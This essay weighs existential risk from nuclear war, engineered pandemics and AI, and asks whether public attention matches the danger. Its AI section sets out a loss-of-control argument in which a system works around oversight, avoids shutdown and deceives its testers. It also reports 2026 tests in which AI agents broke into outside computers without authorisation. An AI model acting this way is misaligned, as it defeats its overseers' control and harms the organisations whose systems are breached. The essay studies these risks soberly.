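# Existential risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and whether public discussion matches the danger

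## What the claim says and how it can be tested

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become. Researchers who study these risks give particular weight to three that people create: nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many of them also say that the three get much less public discussion than the danger warrants. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) says in *Existential risk* that governments, academia and civil society all neglect the subject. The claim of neglect could be true of one threat but not another, and it could have been true twenty years ago but not in 2026.

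### Degrees of catastrophe

A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, though there is no agreed threshold. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) reports that most definitions centre on a large loss of life, such as 10% of the world's people, and include the Black Death. By common estimates, the Black Death killed about that proportion. The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 3 to 6%, so it would not meet a 10% threshold. Near-extinction is a global catastrophe that kills most people but leaves survivors who might rebuild.

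An engineered virus that killed 10% of the world's eight billion people would be a global catastrophe, with 800 million deaths. If it killed 90%, the result would be near-extinction. The 800 million survivors, roughly as many people as were alive in 1750, or their descendants might recover, meaning rebuild a large, technically capable civilisation. If they never did, most researchers in the field would call the outcome an existential catastrophe, even though humans lived on. If the virus killed everyone, the result would be extinction, which is an existential catastrophe by any definition.

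That wide sense of "existential" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide that annihilates a people is local and terminal, and a worldwide recession is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. They would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) lists three forms: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a dystopia in which civilisation survives but stays locked into a terrible state.

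Other definitions are in use. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares four approaches, based on extinction, lost value, lost expected value and lost potential. The US Congress used the narrowest of these. Pielke notes in *Global Existential Risks* that the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 reserves "existential risk" for outcomes that would result in human extinction.

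The choice matters when somebody quotes a probability. Ord's best-known figure puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and it covers all three of his forms. AlterNet used the figure in the headline *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance...* (2020). Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly report it as a one-in-six chance of extinction. Extinction is only one of the three forms, so its probability can't be higher than the figure for all three, and it may be a good deal lower.

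### The three threats

A nuclear war would kill through blast, fire and radiation, and soot from burning cities might then cool the whole planet, an effect scientists call nuclear winter. Bostrom counted an all-out war between the United States and Russia as an existential risk because he thought nobody could be sure humanity would survive it. He did not count a smaller exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan.

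An engineered pandemic would come from an organism that people had altered or made, released either by accident or on purpose. Bostrom's early example is a mousepox virus that Australian researchers modified while trying to develop a contraceptive for pest control. It killed every infected mouse, and half of those they had vaccinated. The virus does not affect humans, but the researchers published the work openly, and Bostrom reports a suspicion that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier.

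The central worry about AI is loss of control, in which systems act against human intentions and people can no longer stop them. In Bostrom's example, someone asks a machine far more intelligent than humans to solve a mathematical problem, and the machine kills that person in the process of turning the matter of the solar system into a calculating device.

Researchers usually group these three risks because people cause them, their effects would be global, and none has yet happened at full scale. Two atomic bombs fell on cities in 1945, but there has never been a large-scale nuclear war, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how often one would occur. Bostrom concluded from this lack of experience that societies cannot learn to handle such risks by trial and error, as they did with fires and epidemics.

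Grouping these three risks together is still a convention. In the assessment that the 2022 Act required, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) grouped AI, nuclear war and severe pandemics with asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and sudden changes of climate. Experts' priorities have also changed. Bostrom's tentative 2002 ranking of sudden extinction scenarios put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology (microscopic self-copying robots) first, ahead of nuclear war, badly programmed superintelligence and engineered viruses.

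Human-made extinction is a young subject. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace the idea through nineteenth-century fiction, but they find that scientists agreed on no plausible means of killing everyone, apart from the eventual running down of the universe, until the second half of the twentieth century, after the atomic bomb had changed their view. Before the first test, some physicists worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but they soon dismissed the fear. *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), signed by eleven scientists and thinkers, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. It distinguished this from a catastrophe such as the loss of everybody in London, New York and Moscow, from which the world might recover within a few centuries. It might not recover from fallout spread over the whole Earth. Bostrom (2002) named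 and defined the general category of existential risk, and Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) brought it to a wide readership.

### Two quantities, many measures

The claim that discussion lags behind the seriousness of the danger compares two quantities, but the people who make it have not always compared the same two. The Manifesto held that the public and many officials had not grasped what a hydrogen-bomb war would involve, which is a gap in understanding. Bostrom in 2002 found it surprising how little systematic work existed, which is a gap in scholarship. Ord told AlterNet that many people would say, if asked, that the long-term future matters as much as the present, but do not act accordingly. Evidence about one of these gaps is of little use in judging the others. For example, more journal articles would narrow the gap Bostrom described but would not by themselves improve the public's understanding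 of nuclear war.

Both sides of the comparison need pinning down. Seriousness could mean the number of deaths in the worst case, or the expected loss, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the harm it would do. Attention could mean stated concern (the worry people report when a pollster asks), or salience, which is how readily a threat comes up unprompted. It could also mean research, legislation or money. A fair test fixes these choices before it looks at the result, and it runs in this order:

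1. Estimate the harm. How many people could each threat kill, and is there a credible way for it to kill everyone?
2. Estimate the probability over a stated period, and ask how good the evidence for the number is.
3. Decide how much worse extinction is than a disaster with survivors. Some philosophers think it enormously worse, because it also forecloses all future generations.
4. Measure the attention each threat gets, in more than one way.
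5. Compare the two sides, threat by threat and date by date.
6. If there is a gap, look for what explains it.

The third step is easy to skip, and some invented numbers show why it shouldn't be. Let one threat have a 1% chance this century of killing 800 million people, and another a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion. The expected loss is the same, eight million deaths:

0.01 × 800 million = 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million

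Someone who counts only deaths should worry equally about the two threats, but someone who thinks extinction is far worse than the sum of its deaths should worry more about the second, even though it is ten times less likely. They could agree on every fact and still disagree about which threat newspapers neglect.

The fifth step is difficult because there is no standard for how much news coverage a given number of expected deaths deserves. We can still ask whether a threat with ten times the expected loss of another gets noticeably more attention, or whether attention rises when the danger does. Even then, a mismatch is not necessarily a mistake, because money spent on a danger that nobody can influence is wasted, however large the danger. Bostrom noted that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if our actions can change its probability substantially.

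The response to pandemics in 2020 shows how much the verdict depends on the measure. Pandemics had plenty of attention if judged by stated concern or by news coverage, which COVID-19 filled in almost every country, though that coverage was about an outbreak in progress rather than engineered organisms that might come later. In the same year, the organisation behind the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, had a budget of about 1.4 million dollars. That figure suggests very little effort, though it leaves out spending by health ministries and laboratories. A threat can rank high in stated concern and low in spending at the same time, so a writer can support either conclusion by reporting only one of the two.

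### The case that some of these threats get too much attention

The test has to allow for the opposite result. The Doomsday Clock has been a symbol of the nuclear danger since 1947, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses it to show how close it judges humanity to be to destroying itself. Protest movements and treaties followed. *A Brief History of Existential Risk and the People Who Worked to Mitigate It* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) starts from the premise that such risks persist "despite garnering significant academic, political, and public attention", which suggests that the subject has not been ignored. By the autumn of 2026, national polls included questions about extinction from AI.

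The astronomer Carl Sagan held that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than claims with less at stake, a remark that opens *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. Sagan publicised the research on nuclear winter, so he can hardly have meant that such predictions are never worth making. But his standard does count against treating a frightening scenario as serious merely because no one has disproved it. Cremer and Kemp suspect that this happens with AI. They argue that imagining any route to extinction takes some speculation, which is less constrained where data are scarce. As a result, AI is often ranked as a greater risk than climate change, about which far more is known.

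This is a reason for caution in the second step, but a weaker one than it first appears. Thin evidence makes an estimate uncertain in both directions, so it doesn't justify setting the probability near zero. A threat we know little about may also be worth researching further, even if it is a poor subject for headlines. Cremer and Kemp's other worry, that alarm can produce bad responses, is harder to dismiss, and if they are right, more attention is not always better. They cite Bostrom's later proposal for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance as a safeguard against dangerous technology, a power that an authoritarian state could take over.

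### Whose idea of a catastrophe?

Cremer and Kemp's main criticism concerns the definitions. They wrote from within the field. The first version of their paper (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) lists their affiliations as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, two of the field's main centres. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three commitments. Transhumanism is the belief that there is value in humans turning into something beyond human. Under total utilitarianism, the goal is the largest possible sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it and whenever they live. Strong longtermism is the view that in some situations we may have an ethical duty to choose whatever is best for the very long run.

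In a later paper, Bostrom counted as existential catastrophes both extinction and any failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. Cremer and Kemp's sharpest example against this definition is a humanity that lives sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. The definition puts this future in the same category as near-term extinction in a nuclear war, and they suspect few people would agree with that.

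Ord's wording avoids the example because it leaves humanity's "potential" open. He proposes that people first make themselves safe and then work out what that potential is in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply that people cannot identify threats to something they have not yet defined. They also ask how drastic a loss of potential must be, and how certain it must be that the loss is permanent, before it counts. Without answers, two careful analysts can draw up different lists of existential risks from the same facts.

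*Calamity Theory*, which comes from outside the field, makes a cruder version of the complaint. Its chapter *Endgame Philosophy* criticizes Bostrom for using a scale on which world wars and mass enslavement do not count as existential. The scale does exclude them, but Bostrom said expressly that an endurable catastrophe may still be extremely serious. That reply does not answer Cremer and Kemp, who are asking who decided what the scale measures.

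They concede that an unpopular moral view may still be correct. But popularity matters when the question is public attention, because a complaint that people neglect a danger is much weaker if those people, fully informed, would not regard the outcome as a disaster. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, and they propose to study the likelihood of catastrophes and of extinction separately from the ethics of which futures are worth having. The test follows that proposal as far as possible by counting deaths and survivors first and introducing values openly at the third step. This avoids most disputes about values for nuclear war and engineered pandemics, since nearly all of the feared harm is death and the collapse that might follow it. It helps less with AI, where part of what researchers fear is a world in which people survive but have permanently lost control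 of their future. How bad that would be depends on which futures one thinks are worth having.

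## Estimating the harm each threat could do

Humans would be hard to wipe out because they live in almost every environment on Earth and can learn about a danger and respond to it. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews what could overcome those advantages. To cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, everywhere, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. That requires much more than killing most people, so for each threat it helps to trace the steps from the first event to mass death and ask who would still be alive at each one.

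### Nuclear war: blast and fire

*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, including about 4,012 deployed with missiles and aircraft. Russia and the United States owned about 83% of this usable stockpile. The world total is far below its 1980s peak of more than 70,000, but the usable stockpile has started to grow again. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts it roughly 130 warheads higher than a year earlier.

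The heat of a nuclear explosion can set fire to materials kilometres away, and collapsing buildings start more fires. For the wider death toll, ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2022 study by Xia and colleagues, who estimate that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. The study works through six imagined wars, each lasting a week:

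| Soot reaching the upper atmosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Explosive power of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food two years on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
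| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The five smaller wars are between India and Pakistan. In the largest war, weapons fall on the United States, Russia, China, Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom.

Even that war would directly kill about 5% of the 6.7 billion people covered by the study. This would be the worst event in recorded history but would fall short of a 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. The study did not model radioactive contamination, which is expected mainly near the targets. Nearly all the feared deaths would come later, from hunger, and would depend on what happens to the smoke.

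### How high the soot rises

Rain and snow clear most smoke out of the lower atmosphere in about a week. The stratosphere lies above the weather, beginning about 7 kilometres up at the poles and as high as 20 kilometres at the equator. Particles there can stay aloft for one to several years, according to the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered. Black soot absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot higher.

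Scientists watched this happen when smoke from the Australian wildfires of 2019 and 2020 climbed from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020. But the large Canadian and Australian fires of recent years each put no more than about 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and the smallest war in the table requires 250 times as much. The wildfires confirm the mechanism, but they don't show whether burning cities would supply enough soot.

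How high the smoke rises depends heavily on the kind of fire. In a firestorm, many fires merge under a single column of rising air, winds rush in from all sides, and nearly everything that can burn does. In an ordinary large fire, the wind drives a moving front and the smoke usually stays lower. The firestorm that followed the bombing of Hamburg in 1943 sent smoke up to an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres. The two atomic bombings of cities had different results. Hiroshima had a firestorm, but the fire at Nagasaki three days later covered only about a quarter as much area. The National Academies list possible reasons: less fuel, gaps that stopped the flames, and hills that shielded part of the city from the heat.

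In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) doubt that much soot would reach the stratosphere. They work at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons. They simulated the smallest war in the table, including the fireballs, the burning cities and the effect on global climate. When they placed five million tonnes of soot at around 9 to 13 kilometres, their climate model gave results similar to those of earlier studies. When they also simulated the fires, these produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, and the vast majority never rose above the altitude of weather systems. They concluded that significant global cooling after a war of this size is highly unlikely.

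The two camps therefore almost entirely agree about what soot does once it is high enough in the atmosphere. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces their disagreement to how each treats the source of the soot and what kind of fire each expects in a dense city.

Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University and a co-author of the famine study, led the objections to the Los Alamos work. He and his colleagues said that the simulated city had too little to burn, that the wind was too strong, that the simulation ended too early, and that it left out the heat released when water vapour condenses into cloud. The Los Alamos group answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019). They ran further simulations with different amounts of fuel, argued that their wind speed of 2.4 metres per second was low enough for a firestorm, and defended the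 short run because most of the soot that can reach the upper atmosphere does so early. They agreed that condensation needed more research and that their simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one is unlikely anyway in the dense centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete.

Leaving out condensation is a real weakness in the Los Alamos work, because condensation can raise a plume by several kilometres. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) modelled the plumes from the same 100-weapon war and fed the soot into a global climate model. Plumes were much lower in drier air. The omission therefore probably biased the Los Alamos heights downwards, but its effect on the amount of soot is harder to estimate, since rain forming inside a plume also washes some of it out. The paper found a negligible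 effect on climate when the smoke stopped at 2 to 4 kilometres and a growing one as the fires became more intense, which puts it somewhere between the two camps.

Most studies that predict severe cooling start from an assumed amount of smoke at an assumed height, as *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020) observes, so they take the disputed step for granted. The fires in Hamburg and Hiroshima aren't enough to dismiss the argument about concrete. The National Academies warn that historical fires may be a poor guide to modern cities, where building materials and safety standards have changed. They also found that researchers have poor data on the flammable material in cities and don't understand well how rubble burns compared with standing buildings.

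The Los Alamos simulations, if they are right, are a reason to worry less about a war in South Asia, but they give us little reason to stop worrying about one between the United States and Russia. They covered 100 bombs of 15 kilotons. The largest war in the table involves 44 times as many weapons, each nearly seven times as powerful, and bigger, hotter fires send smoke higher.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists' views on the climate effects divide largely by employer. Researchers at universities and civilian laboratories generally expect severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories are sceptical. Ross thinks the weapons laboratories' interest in a credible first strike has shaped their judgment. He may be right, but the civilian scientists have commitments too, since many of them believe their findings weaken the case for striking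 first. A scientist's employer is a reason to check the work, but not evidence of how high the smoke would rise.

The National Academies did no modelling of their own and did not choose between the camps. Their main conclusion was that uncertainty builds up at each step from the weapons to the effects on society, and is greatest in the fires and in how people would respond. They found too little modelling and too little testing of the models that exist. They recommended that separate groups run their models on the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists already do. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027. Until researchers do more of this modelling and testing, defensible estimates for the smallest war range from modest effects outside the region to contributing to a famine that kills hundreds of millions of people.

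### From cold to famine

If 150 million tonnes of soot did reach the stratosphere, average temperatures over the world's cropland would fall by up to 14.8°C within a year or two, according to the famine study, compared with 1.5°C after the smallest war. The calories from maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall by around 90% in the third and fourth years. After the smallest war they would fall by 7%, still a bigger drop than any since global records began in 1961. Catches of sea fish would decline less than harvests, but they would provide far too few calories to fill the gap.

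Estimating deaths from lost harvests requires assumptions about how people would use the remaining food. The study assumes that everyone eats the stored food in the first year, that countries then stop all trade in food, and that they give half of their livestock grain to people. It then calculates the most people each country's food could keep alive on 1,911 calories a day, assuming that everyone else gets nothing. The last column of the table counts the people who get nothing.

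The estimated death tolls depend heavily on political assumptions about how food is shared and, for the smaller wars, whether trade continues. If international trade stopped in a year with normal harvests, about 5% of people, or roughly 350 million, would have no food by this method. That is more than the 255 million in the smallest war, where people also eat some of the animal feed. The toll from the smallest war is therefore due at least as much to the loss of trade as to the cold. If people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing, and shared food evenly across the world, there would be enough for everyone even after the largest India–Pakistan war, which under the standard assumptions leaves 2.5 billion people to starve. Such sharing is hard to imagine after a nuclear war, given that more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020 in a world with enough food.

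Much less could be done to prevent starvation after the largest war. If households stopped wasting any food, the number without food would fall only from 5.3 billion to 5.1 billion. The doubtful assumption is that 4,400 weapons would hit cities, which is more than all the warheads that states had deployed in January 2026. The National Academies propose a large-scale scenario for future studies in which 2,000 warheads are aimed at a realistic mix of urban and other targets. They also note that some earlier work assumed a country would fire its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. The estimate of five billion deaths is therefore for a war near the worst that current arsenals allow.

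The study also leaves out factors that would change the toll. It would be lower if farmers switched to hardier crops or people ate emergency foods such as seaweed and mushrooms, and higher with shortages of fuel and fertiliser, killing frosts, and damage from ultraviolet light. The ultraviolet damage could be large, because hot soot speeds up the destruction of the ozone layer. The soot would block the sun at first, but as it cleared, more ultraviolet radiation would reach the ground. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) reviews simulations of a war that produces 150 million tonnes of soot, in which global ozone loss peaks at about 75%.

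### Why many specialists expect survivors of a nuclear war

Even in the worst case in the table, roughly a billion people would still have food two years after the war. This would be near-extinction, with less than a quarter of the population alive in most countries. The count stops at the end of the second year, so the final toll could be higher.

The harm would also be uneven, with the greatest harvest losses in the northern middle and high latitudes, where most of the nuclear-armed states are. Australia does better than almost anywhere because it gets nearly half of its calories from wheat once trade stops, and its spring wheat holds up well in the model. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries, but both would probably face large numbers of refugees. The cold would be worst in the first few years and would last about a decade. A community with working farms could endure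 hunger for that long.

At this step, extinction from nuclear war alone stops being plausible. Something would also have to kill people in the places that could still grow food. The National Academies mention the possibility that spreading snow and ice could reflect more sunlight and keep the Earth cold long after the soot has gone. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives more weight to the possibility of a second disaster striking a weakened world. He judges that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would badly damage humanity's ability to respond to anything else.

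### Engineered pandemics

Disease has killed on a comparable scale before. By one estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, epidemics of several diseases killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after European colonists brought new infections. But infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, and ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction.

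High lethality tends to limit how easily a virus spreads. If a virus kills people or puts them to bed within days, they have less chance to infect others, and healthy people notice the danger and stay away. Natural selection favors strains that spread, whether or not they kill, so a strain that leaves its hosts well enough to move around will often do better than one that doesn't. But a disease can be both widespread and deadly if people pass it on for a long time before they fall ill.

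Someone designing an organism is not limited to the path natural selection would take, and could in principle look for combinations of features that rarely occur together in nature. The mousepox experiment showed that a laboratory change can make a pathogen far deadlier, even by accident. But the designer would lose control of the organism after release. It would keep evolving as it spread, and a milder version could displace the original.

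Extinction is also implausible because a virus that killed most people would still be unlikely to kill the last survivors. If a virus infected 95% of the world's eight billion people and killed 95% of those it infected, both figures would be far beyond any known pandemic, but 780 million people would still be alive. To leave only 10,000 people, it would have to kill more than 99.999% of humanity, including those on remote islands and those with unusual resistance to it.

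A pandemic could also kill people by causing civilisation to collapse. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes two such scenarios from Gopal and colleagues (2023). In the "wildfire" version, one or more diseases spread so fast and kill so many people that supplies of food, water and power fail, along with policing. In the "stealth" version, a disease with a long incubation period infects most of humanity before anyone has symptoms. The stealth version is more worrying for extinction, because isolation works only if people know they need it. A pathogen could also target crops instead of people. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks full extinction is most plausible if one or more pathogens combine with other disasters.

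Somebody would first have to make the organism. Past state programmes had the means to do this, and some small groups have wanted to. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to kill everyone except its own members, tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and attacked people with nerve agents. It came nowhere near its aim, but part of the current worry is that better biotechnology and AI assistance would let a similar group succeed.

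Hong and colleagues tested part of that worry in a randomised trial of 153 laboratory novices, published in February 2026, and found no significant benefit from AI on the main measure. This is good evidence against the most alarming idea, that the AI systems of the time could turn beginners into competent virologists, but weaker evidence against a smaller effect. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5% of novices would finish a hard task unaided and 10% would finish it with AI. In a trial of this size, split evenly, about four people would succeed without AI and eight with it, a difference that often arises by chance, so the trial would probably miss such a doubling. Its results also don't show how much AI helps people who already have training, or how much systems released after the trial would help.

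A mirror bacterium would be built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary bacteria use. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known organisms use the same hand for the same kind of molecule. In 2024 a group of leading biologists warned of a risk "of unprecedented scope and scale" and called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. They argued that these organisms would probably resist the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, and evade the immune defences of humans, animals and plants, which have to fit the molecules they attack.

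If the warning about mirror bacteria is right, these organisms would escape several of the limits that make extinction by disease unlikely. Bacteria living in soil and water would not need to pass from person to person, so they could persist where a virus would run out of hosts. They could infect crops and livestock as well as people, and remoteness would give less protection if they could spread through the environment. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, and people can still decide not to. The warning is therefore inferred from known biology, and nobody has seen how they would fare outside a laboratory. The danger depends heavily on whether they could find enough to eat, since many nutrients have the wrong handedness for them.

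### Three ways AI could cause a catastrophe

AI could lead to mass death through misuse, the failure of critical systems, or loss of control. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes two forms of misuse. Armed forces could use AI to fight more destructive wars, or their use of it could escalate a conflict. Scientists could also use AI to develop dangerous biological and other technologies faster than governments can manage them. In both cases, something other than AI would do the killing, such as a nuclear weapon or a virus, and its destructive potential sets the worst case. Misuse of AI therefore makes the other two threats worse but doesn't add a new way for humanity to end.

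Critical systems could fail without any intent to cause harm. If power grids, banks and food distributors came to rely on the same few AI systems, a shared fault could stop them all at once. People in cities might soon run short of food and clean water, and a long failure could kill enormous numbers. Extinction would still be unlikely, because nothing would be deliberately killing the survivors. People who grow their own food would suffer least, and engineers could try to restore service by other means.

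Loss of control is different because the danger could keep responding to what people do. ÓhÉigeartaigh calls it the most discussed AI scenario and the one most directly linked to extinction. The argument for it has five premises:

1. Developers build a system that acts on its own and plans better than humans do.
2. Its goals do not fully match what people want.
3. It treats human oversight as an obstacle and works around it.
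4. It gains enough power that people can't stop it.
5. What it then does kills everyone, or leaves the survivors permanently without control of their future.

Each premise builds on the ones before it, so the argument fails if any of them is false.

### The premises and the sceptics' replies

**Systems that plan better than humans.** ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that a rapidly growing number of research leaders think AI that plans better than humans is feasible within decades or even years. Two well-known critics doubt that current methods will produce it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, regards large language models as a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, because they learn mainly from text and lack a working model of the physical world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that such models are unreliable when a problem differs from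 what they have seen before. These objections are serious, but AI systems have improved a great deal while LeCun and Marcus have been raising them. The objections are also limited to current methods. LeCun thinks other designs could reach human-level intelligence, and Marcus also favours a different approach. If they are right, the danger will come later, from AI built in a different way.

**Goals that differ from ours.** Many AI scientists regard making a highly capable system share human goals as a central unsolved problem. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, replies that companies do not hand important decisions to untested machines. A system that followed instructions too literally, or lacked common sense, would fail in minor roles long before it was given a major one. This is a good reply to the old story of a machine that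 destroys the world by misreading its orders, but a weaker one to the concern that a system could understand what its testers want and behave accordingly until it has more freedom. The paper treats such deception as a problem that engineers can study and manage. Whether they can depends on how well tests in safe conditions predict behaviour in dangerous ones.

**Working around oversight.** A system with almost any goal will make less progress towards it if somebody switches it off, so a good enough planner could conclude that it should avoid being switched off. LeCun objects that the urge to dominate evolved in social animals and has no necessary connection with intelligence, and that designers can build machines whose objectives include firm limits. He is probably right about the urge, but the argument doesn't require a machine to hate people or to want power for its own sake. His point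 about design is better, though recent evidence gives some reason not to be complacent about it. In 2026, during tests, AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers without their developers' authorisation. This shows that systems can exceed their limits in pursuit of a task, but not that they have lasting aims of their own or that people could not have stopped them.

**Enough power to prevail.** Narayanan and Kapoor object most strongly on this point. They distinguish what a system can do from the power it has over the world. Power also takes money, equipment and permission, which institutions are slow to grant. Defenders can use AI too. Marcus's doubts about reliability also apply, since a plan to overcome all human resistance would have many steps, and a system that often makes mistakes would probably give itself away. These objections weaken if people become less cautious. If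 companies and governments give AI agents wide access because competitors are doing the same, a system would not have to seize much. A system that could copy itself widely or persuade people to act for it would also be harder to contain than one that relied on a single data centre.

**Extinction, or permanent loss of control.** ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of an AI that remakes the Earth's environment for its own purposes and kills everyone because it is indifferent to their survival. The reasons for expecting survivors of a war or a pandemic would no longer hold. Soot eventually falls out of the sky, and a virus can't look for people on a remote island, but an AI able to remake the environment could notice that a refuge was in its way. If the earlier premises hold, extinction therefore seems more plausible from loss of control than from the other two threats. Even then, it would not follow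 automatically, because the AI might have no reason to spend effort on people who could not threaten it, or its goals might include some concern for them. People could then live on without any say over their future.

In 2023 many leading technologists signed an open letter calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The argument has thus persuaded informed people, though many other research leaders consider such outcomes highly unlikely. Neither group has anything like the famine model, in which critics can challenge each estimate of tonnes and calories. The later steps by which AI might cause extinction are still matters of argument, because they involve machines that do not yet exist.

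The three threats compare as follows, with AI represented by loss of control:

| | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Direct deaths within days or weeks; most famine deaths within about two years | Months to years; a long incubation period could hide the early spread | Unknown; control could slip away gradually or quickly |
| **Reach** | Blast and fire near targets; cooling worldwide if enough soot rises, with the worst losses in the north | Potentially worldwide, but isolated groups are hard to infect; mirror bacteria might also spread through the environment | Potentially worldwide, with no refuge that a capable system could not find |
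| **Chance of survivors** | Very high; about a billion people still have food in the worst modelled war | High for a single conventional pathogen; much less certain for mirror bacteria | Uncertain; everyone could die, or most people could live on without control |
| **Quality of evidence** | Best of the three: physical models, two bombed cities and wildfires, but a basic dispute about soot | Good on past epidemics; little on engineered ones; mirror bacteria are untested theory | Weakest on the final steps: some evidence from present systems, and otherwise argument |

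## Estimating how likely each catastrophe is

Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from records of past crashes. No such record exists for these three catastrophes, so researchers count near misses, multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, ask experts, or hold tournaments in which forecasters compete and argue. The resulting percentages look similar even when the evidence behind them is very different.

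### Counting near misses

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that a real attack would be so small and told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. In November 1979 US warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario was running on the live system. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine that US ships were harassing reportedly wanted to ready a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it, though the crew's accounts differ.

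In its October 2026 report, the international Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. The close calls are more useful for estimating the risk of nuclear war, because an accident such as a dropped bomb can do terrible local harm without making war more likely.

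To turn that count into a probability, we also need the chance that a typical close call would have ended in war. Twenty-one close calls in 63 years is about 33 in a century. If each had a 0.1% chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance of at least one war in a century would be about 3%. At 1% each it would be 28%, and at 10% each it would be 97%. Nobody knows which figure to use. Petrov's story can support a high figure, because so much seemed to depend on one man's hunch, or a low one, because his superiors would still have had to believe the alarm and decide to fire.

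Near misses are real events that show which safeguards are weak, but governments keep some of them secret, and there is no agreed rule for what counts as one. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, describes the same dispute over biological weapons among participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament. Some wanted to include attempted or suspected attacks, but most counted only attacks that had met the question's threshold for deaths. This gave them a starting rate of zero for most of the bioweapons questions.

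Natural disease has a longer record. From it, most of the tournament's teams estimated around a 0.3% chance each year of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period, which would mean at least a 20% chance by 2100 if nothing had changed. Superforecasters, who have a track record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, lowered this to 3.6%, and specialists in biological risk lowered it to 8.1%. These adjustments, most often made because medicine has improved, affected the final estimates more than the historical record did.

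Estimating likelihood from past events means assuming that conditions stay roughly the same. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed each to inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the caps. The expiry therefore mainly removed the treaty's legal limits. Both countries can now lawfully put more warheads on missiles they already have, which would increase the harm a war could do.

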